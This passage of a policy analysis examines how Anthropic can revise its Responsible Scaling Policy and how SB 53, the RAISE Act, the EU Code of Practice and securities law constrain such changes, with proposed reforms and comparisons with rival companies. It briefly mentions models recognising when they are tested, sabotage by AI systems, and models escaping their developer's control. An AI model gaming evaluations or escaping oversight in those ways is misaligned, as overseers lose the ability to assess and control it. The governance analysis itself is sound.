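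If a company publishes a change on the day it takes effect, outsiders can object only once it is in force. Late objections can still work, as when readers' comments on version 3.0 led Anthropic to reword two passages 37 days later. But a company that has just loosened a threshold could release a model or finish a training run in that time. If the critics turned out to be right, it could withdraw the model from customers, but it would still have the model and whatever its researchers had learned from using it.

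Anthropic could also break or amend these publication rules, since they are part of the same voluntary policy. A statute is harder to escape.

### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, too late to apply to the amendments of 2024 and 2025. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Anthropic qualifies, with revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025 according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that thezvi quotes.

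A large developer must write, implement, comply with, and publish a frontier AI framework, which documents its procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, and when to update the framework.

| When | What the developer must do |
| --- | --- |
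| At least once a year | Review the framework and update it as appropriate |
| After a material modification | Publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days |
| When it releases a new or substantially modified model | Publish summaries of the risk assessments it made under the framework, their results, and other steps it took to follow the framework |
| Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally |
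| When it redacts a published document | Describe and justify the redaction as far as security allows, and keep the full text for five years |

The act's most important requirement is that large developers comply with their own frameworks. A company that breaks a voluntary policy may lose people's trust, but a large developer that breaks its framework can also face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. It can face the same penalty for failing to publish a required document or for making certain false statements. Only California's Attorney General can bring the case.

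### May a company weaken its framework?

The act allows a company to lower its thresholds or weaken its safeguards, as long as it publishes the new version of its framework and explains the change. The Legislature set no minimum strength for either. The act also does not require a company to pause when its safeguards are late, unless the company has promised to do so in its framework.

SB 53 deliberately omits the ban in its predecessor, SB 1047, on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. An analysis for a California Assembly committee described SB 53 as much narrower and "very light-touch", and said it relies on transparency to keep developers accountable.

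A company still has to describe how it approaches all ten subjects, so a framework with no thresholds would probably not comply. But the company could replace a demanding threshold with an easy one, because the act covers the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer" and leaves the choice of threshold to the company.

Suppose a company's framework requires two people to approve any access to a model's weights. On 3 May, the company reduces this to one person. On 5 May, it releases a model whose weights one employee can access alone, and on 2 June it publishes the new framework with a justification. The company has met the 30-day deadline, even though the public learned of the change four weeks after the release.

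The Attorney General could argue that the company was breaking its framework during those four weeks, because the only published version still required two approvals. The company would answer that it was following the framework as modified. The act doesn't specify which version applies in the meantime. The company would avoid the problem by publishing the new text on 3 May, as Anthropic's own rule for the RSP would require.

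The Legislature also left "material modification" undefined, so the company first decides whether a change is big enough to publish and justify, although the Attorney General can dispute that decision. The act doesn't set a standard for the justification, so a company might meet the requirement with one honest sentence, such as "we think this safeguard's burdens outweighed its benefits".

The justification does have to be honest, so a company could break the law by misstating why it amended its policy. Developers must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Suppose the company in the example said that a second approval added no security, while its internal messages showed that engineers considered it essential but couldn't finish the system in time. The change itself would be lawful, but the explanation might not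 be. The company would have a defence only if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances.

### Anthropic's second framework

Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF) on 19 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail how it would comply with SB 53. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that the FCF would be its compliance framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while the RSP would remain its voluntary safety policy. Anthropic repeated this distinction in July 2026.

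The Attorney General would therefore most naturally enforce the FCF, and amending the RSP doesn't change the FCF. If a promise appears only in the RSP, Anthropic can drop it without the 30-day justification that SB 53 requires. But if the promise is also in the FCF, Anthropic would have to amend the FCF as well, and explain why, to be released from it.

The two documents also cover different risks, according to Anthropic's July description of them.

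| Risk | RSP threshold | Covered by the FCF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | No | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | No | Yes |
| Sabotage by AI systems | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Not as a separate threshold | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | No | Yes |
| Automated R&D | Yes | Not listed |

Some of the risks that Anthropic removed from the RSP in February therefore remained in its legal framework. Automated R&D is covered by the RSP, but neither the FCF nor SB 53 names it as a risk. Under the act, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's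 or user's control. Faster AI research could make such incidents more likely, but a change to the definition of "dramatic acceleration" is less directly related to the risks the law covers than a change to a weapons threshold.

The Attorney General could argue that the RSP is also a frontier AI framework, whatever Anthropic calls it, but the argument that the whole RSP is legally binding is weak. In its favor, the RSP is also a set of documented procedures for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic writes in version 3.4 that the policy "may serve some regulatory requirements", and on its transparency page it groups the RSP and the FCF together as its "AI Safety Frameworks". But the act requires a large developer to have *a* framework, and Anthropic has publicly identified which document fills that role. The RSP also doesn't use the statutory definition of catastrophic risk. The argument would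 be stronger for any part of the RSP that Anthropic had adopted by reference in the FCF.

SB 53 applies to the RSP more directly through its ban on misleading statements, which covers what a developer says about managing catastrophic risk in any document, including a voluntary policy or its changelog. If Anthropic wrote in the RSP that a safeguard against biological weapons was running when it knew it wasn't, the RSP's separation from the framework SB 53 requires would be no defence.

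When Anthropic announced the FCF, it wrote that SB 53 made transparency practices compulsory and so ensured that "these commitments can't be abandoned quietly". Less than ten weeks later, the company removed the duty to pause from the RSP. The removal was consistent with the earlier statement, which was about transparency, because Anthropic announced it openly. But the law did not protect the promise to pause itself.

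### Would California find out?

In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) points out the law's biggest practical weakness. The law creates no systematic way to check whether companies follow their frameworks, so enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblower tips, and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

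Whistleblowers have more protection under SB 53 than under the RSP alone. The act protects employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which include thefts of model weights and losses of control that cause deaths. These employees can go to the Attorney General if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. In the second case, they don't need to show that the company broke a rule, so an employee who believes that a properly adopted amendment has made a model dangerous could report the danger to the state.

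Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and update them monthly on any investigation. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, so the new protections don't cover them.

The summaries that companies send to the Office of Emergency Services might reveal a problem with a model that the public can't use. That could matter if a company is already using a powerful model in its own research. But the law exempts the summaries from public records requests, so outside critics can't compare them with an amendment to the company's safety policy.

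The penalty may not deter a large company. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million in an early version of the bill to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every 16 minutes. The Legislature didn't specify how to count violations, so a long breach involving several models might cost much more than $1 million. The act also doesn't explicitly let a court stop training or withdraw a model because the developer broke its framework. Bad publicity and a public lawsuit would probably deter Anthropic more than the fine.

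Congress could also replace the state's rules under SB 53 with a federal law that preempts them. Anthropic has asked for a federal transparency law that would require companies to publish their frameworks and make it illegal to lie about following them. ARI opposes using SB 53 as the national model because the national rules would then also lack verification.

### New York

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it didn't govern any of the RSP amendments made up to early December 2026. Its final version is close to SB 53 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

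Like California, New York therefore relies mainly on disclosure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds that across the American states the most restrictive proposals for frontier AI failed, while more modest bills that "mirror industrial practice" became law. Lawmakers who copy existing company policies are likely to copy the freedom to revise them. I expect a company could lawfully weaken its framework in New York too, if it published the change.

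The relevant Anthropic document there is again probably the FCF. In its February announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic named the requirements of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice, and said it addresses them through public documents including the FCF.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes safety duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Anthropic has signed the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which gives these companies a recognised way to show that they comply. The duties apply whether or not a company signs the code.

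Signatories must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework, and any update to it, within five business days of confirming it. Each update needs a version number, a date, and a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. The AI Office doesn't have to approve updates, so a company can still adopt a weaker rule before any official has read it. But officials then see the full text, while the company may have to publish only a summary, or in some cases nothing.

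| | RSP version 3.4 | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's document | The RSP | The FCF | The FCF, possibly with others |
| Deadline after a change | Publish by the day it takes effect | Publish within 30 days if the change is material | Send to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it |
| Explanation | Must record the differences | Must give a justification | Must explain how and why |
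| Who can punish a breach | No outside body | California's Attorney General | The European Commission, if the company has breached the AI Act |

The code also restricts the content of a framework more than SB 53 does. Signatories promise to keep their frameworks at least state of the art, and to decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable before they go ahead with it. If the risks are not acceptable, a signatory has to reduce them before proceeding, for example by restricting the model or withholding it from the market. METR's (2025) template for safety frameworks, which is based mainly on the code, has one section on this "risk acceptance determination" and another on how soon the company expects its models to reach higher tiers of risk.

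This is the closest thing in current law to the duty Anthropic removed from the RSP. It is still flexible, because a company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and is the first to apply them. But if the company loosened them just before a release, the AI Office could ask whether the new framework was state of the art, while an official in California would have no similar standard to apply.

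The possible penalties are also much larger. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. About $138 million would be 3% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. The Commission can also require a company to reduce a risk, and can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market. These powers apply to breaches of the AI Act, so the Commission couldn't use them merely because Anthropic reworded a voluntary policy that plays no part in its compliance.

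### What the stock market listing added

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and investors can now sue if the company misleads them about its safety policy. People who bought shares in the offering can sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contained an important false statement or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They generally don't have to prove that Anthropic meant to deceive them. For later statements, such as those in quarterly reports or interviews, investors usually have to show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly and that they lost money as a result.

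Neither rule requires Anthropic to keep its policy. Suppose Anthropic reports in February 2027 that all its most capable models have ASL-3 protections. If the Board has already dropped those protections, the report is false. If the Board drops them in March, the report was accurate when Anthropic published it, and investors can't sue merely because the policy changed. The case is harder if the Board decided in January to drop the protections in March. The report would be literally true, but investors could argue that Anthropic had misled them by leaving out the decision.

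Taking as long to change the policy as Anthropic did with version 3.0 could therefore be riskier for a listed company. Employees worked on version 3.0 for about a year while the promise to pause was still public. If Anthropic did the same today and cited the old promise to reassure investors, its internal drafts could become evidence against it.

The company could also face legal liability for describing something as a possibility after it has happened. A federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue Facebook for warning that outsiders might misuse its data when it already knew they had. Anthropic faced a similar risk with its October warning about accelerating AI progress, which it updated twice before the listing.

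Investors could also sue over false statements about past caution. According to the Indian Express, Anthropic disclosed in its October prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. If Anthropic's statement were false, buyers of the shares might have a claim. But they couldn't use the statement to make the company delay another model.

At a valuation of $2 trillion, a 1% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost shareholders $20 billion. Anthropic wouldn't necessarily owe investors that much, but even a small part of it would exceed any likely penalty under California's SB 53. That gives the company's lawyers a strong reason to check what it says about its safeguards.

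It also gives them a reason to promise less. A company is safer from lawsuits if it warns investors about everything that might go wrong and avoids precise commitments. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* counts about 80 pages of risk factors in the draft prospectus, compared with 48 describing the business. In one, Anthropic conceded that its models may recognise when they are being tested, which makes their safety harder to assess. Such warnings are useful to readers, but also make it harder for investors to claim later that the company deceived them. Even so, thezvi thought Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, investors have less to hold Anthropic to, because they can't easily claim to have relied on sacrifices it never promised.

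## Telling correction from evasion, and rules that would make weakening harder

California law lets Anthropic weaken its safety framework if it publishes and explains the change, and no law stops the Board from rewording the RSP. Outsiders therefore have to judge whether an amendment fixed a mistake or let the company avoid a burden.

### Two views of a policy that can change

Fourteen months before version 3.0, Karnofsky (2024) made the case for easy revision in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products*. He argued that nobody understood the main risks of AI well, and that research alone could take decades to change that. He therefore wanted companies to publish rough commitments early and improve them with experience, much as they release a first version of a product. He asked critics to worry less about how rigorous the first drafts were and more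 about how often companies revised them and whether companies settled the questions the drafts had left open.

On this view, the early thresholds were guesses, and a company that can't correct them will have to stop some harmless work while missing some real dangers. Version 1.0 required a sixfold safety margin in testing, which nobody knew how to measure, so keeping it would have protected no one. GovAI also thinks it's good that Anthropic keeps revising the policy, because the current frameworks won't stay adequate as models improve.

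The opposite view is that a promise matters most when it becomes hard to keep. If the company can rewrite it then, a regulator, a rival or a job applicant can't rely on it when making plans. The 2023 announcement *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long Term Benefit* compared the policy to the testing that car and aircraft makers do before they sell a product. But a car maker doesn't write the official safety standard, and can't lower it after a bad crash test. Anthropic did disclose in the same announcement that its Board could change the policy after consulting the Trust.

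A commenter quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* noticed that critics of the February rewrite tended to talk about broken promises, while its defenders talked about consequences. Oliver Habryka answered that both were right. He thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to drop it, but that people should still hold the company accountable for making the promise.

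Karnofsky defends changes that follow from something the company has learned. His argument is harder to apply when the company has learned only that it can't meet its own rule in time. Anthropic says it will try not to lower its Roadmap goals simply because it can't achieve them, but it has not said the same about the thresholds.

### Five tests

A change that loosens the rules is only weak evidence of evasion. If the thresholds were honest guesses, some would have been too strict and others too lax, so corrections should go both ways. But even an honest company will probably loosen its rules more often than it tightens them, because staff notice overly strict rules, which delay their work, more readily than lax ones.

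**Timing.** In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thought it better to drop a promise openly and early than to change the policy quietly just before a release. A late change can still be innocent, since people often find a rule's flaws when they first apply it. Anthropic released models so often in 2026 that almost any date was close to a release, so a change's timing should count against it only if the rule being changed would have affected a nearby release or deadline.

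**Effect.** The most informative test is whether the old text would have required something that the new text doesn't. If not, the amendment may have been unwise, but it didn't evade a requirement. This test is also usually the hardest to apply, because the answer depends on test results and security details that Anthropic keeps private.

To tell a correction from an evasion, it helps to ask whether Anthropic would have wanted the change even if its safeguards had been finished or its models had been much weaker. Either way, it would have wanted to explain what "doubling" meant in version 3.1. It's harder to see why a company that comfortably met the old insider standard would have narrowed it.

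A change passes the **independent review** test if someone with no stake in Anthropic, and enough access to judge the change's effects, published a view on it before it took effect. The Trust's advice doesn't count because neither the Trust nor the Board has published it.

The table applies the tests to every revision except version 3.2, which only added oversight. "Unsettled" means the public evidence isn't enough to answer the question.

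| Version | Direction | Timing | Would the old text have required more? | Does the reason hold apart from convenience? | Published independent review beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 | Mixed: looser on self-replication and testing dates, stricter on AI research | Just after a missed testing deadline | Yes on testing dates. Unsettled on self-replication | Partly: fixed tests do go out of date, but a three-day delay doesn't justify three extra months | None known |
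| 2.1 | Mixed: adds a weapons threshold, drops the promise to define the next level's tests early | Seven weeks before ASL-3 took effect | Very probably | Partly: the levels had changed meaning, but that doesn't explain the later deadline | None known |
| 2.2 | Looser | Eight days before ASL-3 took effect | Unsettled | Partly for weapons, weakly for AI research | None known |
| 3.0 | Looser on pausing, stricter on disclosure | Two weeks after Anthropic's doubts about Opus 4.6, but possibly up to two years before the costliest thresholds | Perhaps a written safety case soon, and probably a pause later | Partly: the danger from careless rivals is real, but the old text already had an exception for it | None known |
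| 3.1 | Mostly stricter | No affected deadline known | Probably not | Yes: readers had found two possible meanings | None known, though readers' comments prompted the change |
| 3.3 | Mixed: looser for models that help experts without replacing them, stricter on the size of the damage | Two weeks before Mythos 5 | Probably, though not a pause | Unsettled: Anthropic barely explained it | None known |
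| 3.4 | Looser than 3.1, though perhaps not than 3.0 | One week before the date that METR later assessed | Unsettled | Partly: it makes sense for a year of slow progress, which 2026 wasn't | None known |

Version 3.1 looks most like a correction, and version 2.2 looks most like an evasion because Anthropic loosened a standard days before applying it and gave a reason that covered only part of the danger. Version 3.3 had similar timing, but the change mattered less because by then crossing the threshold no longer led to a pause.

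Version 3.0 doesn't fit well as either a correction or an evasion. Anthropic said openly that it wasn't willing to pause alone, rather than claiming that the old duty had been a drafting mistake or disguising the removal as a technical fix. The tests are less useful here because the disagreement is over whether Anthropic should have given up the duty at all.

The remaining questions are unsettled because specific documents are missing. Anthropic would need to publish, for version 2.0, its models' scores on the old replication tasks; for version 2.2, an assessment of its security against the old footnote; and for version 3.4, its estimate of how fast it would have progressed without AI. Anthropic may have good reasons to keep parts of these secret, but it could show those parts to a reviewer.

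The results of the tests can also change as evidence comes out. A reader who applied them to version 3.4 in July 2026 would have judged it too generously, because METR didn't report until November how close Anthropic had been to the threshold.

### Rules that would delay a weakening change

The footnote of 14 May 2025, which narrowed the insider standard eight days before Anthropic released Opus 4, is a good test case for possible reforms.

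Under a 30-day notice rule, Anthropic would publish an amendment a month before adopting it. Until then it would follow whichever text was stricter on each point, so stricter provisions could still take effect at once. If Anthropic had announced the footnote on 14 May, the looser wording would have applied from 13 June. It could have met the old standard for Opus 4, covered any gap with interim measures, or delayed the model's release by 22 days. Greenblatt published his objections on 23 May, when the amendment was already in force. With a notice period, they would have appeared three weeks before it took effect.

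A notice period would delay honest corrections too. It could also tell thieves which defences a company was about to drop, and it would need an exception for emergencies, which a company might apply too broadly. But a month's wait for a footnote about insiders would have done Anthropic little harm unless the company fell short of the old standard, in which case the wait would have been most valuable.

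A freeze would tie each model to the policy text in force when its testing began. Anthropic hasn't said when it began full testing of Opus 4, but it almost certainly did so before 14 May, so a freeze would have required it to protect the model under the old footnote. It could still have adopted the new footnote for later models at any time.

The freeze has to apply model by model. Anthropic released Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 within about two months in 2026, so a company-wide freeze during testing would almost never have ended. But staff would then have to follow several versions of the policy at once. This is awkward for security because models often share the same computers, so the strictest version would in practice apply to all of them. A company could also amend the policy the day before testing starts, or delay the official start of testing, so the freeze would work best with a notice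 period.

### Giving the Trust a veto

Anthropic could give the Trust a veto by changing a few words to require both the Board and the Trust to approve amendments. It already requires both approvals for Risk Reports that rely heavily on the danger from rival models.

In May 2025, the trustees could then have refused to approve the footnote until Anthropic told them how many employees it affected and whether the company met the old wording. But a veto helps only if the trustees understand what they are voting on, and they might not have asked. Anthropic didn't promise them regular briefings until April 2026, and a trustee who knew only that the company wanted to clarify a security footnote would have had little reason to object.

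Requiring the Trust's consent could let a small group with limited technical knowledge block necessary changes. Trustees might also hesitate to approve anything that critics could call a weakening, and leave a bad rule in place because nobody would blame them for it. Anthropic could reduce these risks by requiring consent only for changes that loosen the policy and by giving the trustees their own technical adviser.

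### Rules that would expose a weakening change

Anthropic already has a procedure for outside review of Risk Reports and could use it for amendments too. A reviewer would receive the old text, the proposed text and confidential information about the models in testing. The reviewer would mainly check whether any current model or safeguard would fail the old version but pass the new one. Anthropic requires its reviewers to keep confidential information secret but otherwise lets them publish what they like, including complaints about how the company treated them.

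A reviewer in May 2025 could have counted the employees who had access to the relevant systems, or could request it, and compared Anthropic's security with the standard in the old footnote. Greenblatt, as an outsider, could do neither. The reviewer could then have published a short finding, such as "Anthropic meets the old standard except for one group of staff", without describing the weak point.

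Anthropic hopes eventually to have outside reviewers finish before the Board and the Trust look at a Risk Report, but doesn't yet require it. For amendments this order would be essential, because criticism that arrives after the vote can't inform it.

Review costs time and money, and few organisations can do it well. METR spent eleven weeks assessing Anthropic's research speed. Checking one footnote would take far less work, but checking a complete rewrite might take as much. A company might also choose a lenient reviewer. Anthropic's legislative proposal suggested rating evaluators and assigning them to companies to prevent such "evaluator shopping", according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Reviewers of amendments could be assigned in the same way.

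The easiest reform would be for Anthropic to report, for a year after each amendment, whether its models and safeguards would have passed the previous version as well as the current one. In its May 2025 report on activating ASL-3, Anthropic assessed its security only against the new footnote, and this rule would have required one more section on the old one. The phrase "most insider risk" was vague, so Anthropic might have had to write that it couldn't tell whether it complied, but even that would have given readers more information than they have now.

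This rule would also have helped in 2026, without delaying a release. In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic would have had to say whether the model met the earlier threshold of being able to "significantly help" a weapons team. In August, it would have had to compare its progress with both the version 3.1 and version 3.4 thresholds.

Reporting against both the old and new texts wouldn't require many new procedures. Anthropic already promises to report noteworthy changes to the safeguards it has described in a Risk Report, and to make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. The new rule would extend this to changes in the policy's requirements. It would duplicate some work and cause some embarrassment. A determined company could still report that it had failed to meet the old text and carry on.

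Reporting against both texts should come first, since it takes the least effort and would answer the question that outsiders most often can't answer themselves. A notice period for changes that loosen the policy would be the best addition, because it would give people time to use that answer.

The Board could repeal all five reforms by amending the policy. Anthropic could make this harder by applying each rule to its own removal. For example, it would have to give a month's notice before abolishing the notice period. It could also copy the rules into its compliance framework for California, so that ignoring them would be illegal until Anthropic removed them.

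### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind change their policies

Anthropic's main rivals also write their own safety policies and can revise them. The versions compared here date from 2025, and the details may have changed since.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone they appoint decides. The board can review and reverse the decision but doesn't have to approve it first. Anthropic's clause is stricter because its Board must approve changes before they take effect. OpenAI also promises to review the framework at least once a year.

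OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions limit the content of a change as well as the procedure for making it, and Anthropic's amendment clause has no conditions of that kind.

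In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which it has since revised, Google DeepMind said it would review the framework periodically and expected it to evolve. It also said that its adoption of the protections might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. It gave company councils a role in reviewing its response when a model reached a dangerous level of ability, but was much less specific than Anthropic about how the framework itself could be changed.

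Anthropic has the firmest procedure of the three companies, at least on paper, and OpenAI has the clearest conditions for one kind of loosening. None of the three needs outside permission.

### Amodei's proposals for legislation

Anthropic writes in version 3.4 that its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties decided which developers had to argue that their systems were safe, and whether those arguments were good enough. Amodei went further in his November essay, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" (quoted by thezvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

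Amodei called his five principles "an early outline". Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describe all five.

| Principle | What the law would do | What Anthropic does now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | Require an assessment when a company starts training a new frontier model, starts using it internally or releases it, and require companies to disclose serious incidents | Publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, and analyses of some models in between |
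| Testing and auditing | Require tests by a government agency or a licensed third party, and let the authorities stop training, internal use or release if the risk to society is unacceptable | The CEO and the RSO judge the risk |
| Embedded evaluators | Give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's | Has begun to do this voluntarily |
| Speed limit | Require a wait of about 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more capable model to improve the next one, and let the agency extend it | Is trying a 14-day wait |
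| Pacing the frontier | Let the authorities stop training or deployment if a model reaches a certain level of ability without matching safeguards | Promises to delay only under certain conditions concerning its competitors |

The last principle closely resembles the duty that Anthropic removed from the RSP in February. Amodei said a model that reached such a level would need "corresponding improvements in safety and security", according to the Associated Press story carried by WPXI. Under the old policy, though, Anthropic judged its own models and could rewrite the rule.

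A law would also address Anthropic's main objection to pausing, that careless rivals would overtake it. If an agency could stop every American developer at the same threshold, none of them would gain from weaker safeguards. Foreign developers would remain a problem. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which also proposes regulating when companies may develop models above a given level of ability, argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. It recommends starting with domestic rules and expanding them into international coordination.

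If the law requires each company to set its own thresholds, as California's does, the company can still amend them. It loses that power only if the legislature or an agency writes the thresholds and someone outside the company decides whether a model has reached them. Even then, the proposal would allow the authorities to stop a model but wouldn't necessarily require them to. An agency under political pressure could decline to act, or interpret a threshold as generously as a company might.

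Under such a law, Anthropic would have had to ask an agency to narrow the insider standard in May 2025. A US agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and explain its final decision, and a court can strike the rule down if the explanation is too weak. Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard while it waited, probably for many months. The agency might also have refused a reasonable request because it didn't understand the technical details.

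### The cost of fixing thresholds in law

The main drawback of making the policy harder to weaken is that corrections would also be slower. Anthropic revised its policy eight times in less than three years, and at least some of those revisions fixed real mistakes. If Congress had copied the 2023 threshold for self-replicating models into a statute, companies might still have to apply it, even though Anthropic decided within thirteen months that those early abilities didn't call for stronger safeguards.

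In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules based on a model's features, such as the computing power used to train it, can quickly become outdated, and that even a regulator with the power to update them might struggle to do so. They also point out that a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. They would therefore regulate the large companies that develop the most powerful AI rather than particular models.

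Their criticism is mainly about which models a law should cover, so it doesn't rule out safety thresholds for the companies it does cover. It even fits Anthropic's automated R&D threshold well, since part of that threshold measures how fast progress is accelerating. In November, Anthropic declared the threshold met without naming a model that had reached it. A law that applied only to individual models might have missed this.

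To keep legal thresholds current, Anthropic has proposed that the government review the criteria at least once a year and eventually replace limits based on computing power with limits based on ability, according to The Decoder. Yearly review would be fast for a regulator but slower than Anthropic, which reworded its automated R&D threshold twice in just over three months. The proposal would also require companies to publish a risk report at least every six months and to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says the risk reports and regular independent evaluation would go further than California and New York do.

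Critics doubt that the November proposals would change much. thezvi supports required risk assessments but can't see how to write a requirement that an unwilling company couldn't game. He cites Anthropic, which wrote one framework for California's law and kept another as its real policy. He also notes that the big developers already test their models before release, so requiring tests achieves little unless a bad result has consequences. He thinks companies have given embedded evaluators useful access, but less than a real employee would have, partly to protect trade secrets.

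Others object that the proposals stop short of a ban. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI that is too powerful for humans to control. A permanent ban would leave companies no threshold to reword, but someone would still have to define "too powerful", and companies would have strong reason to dispute the definition.

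Moving the thresholds into law also gives companies a reason to lobby for weaker ones, and a later Congress could repeal them. Amodei's position on state law would protect somewhat against this. According to Lotz, he wants any federal law to be "primarily" a floor, with states free to set stricter rules in most areas. If Congress loosened a threshold, California or New York could keep the old one, and a company wanting to escape it would have to persuade each state's legislature separately.
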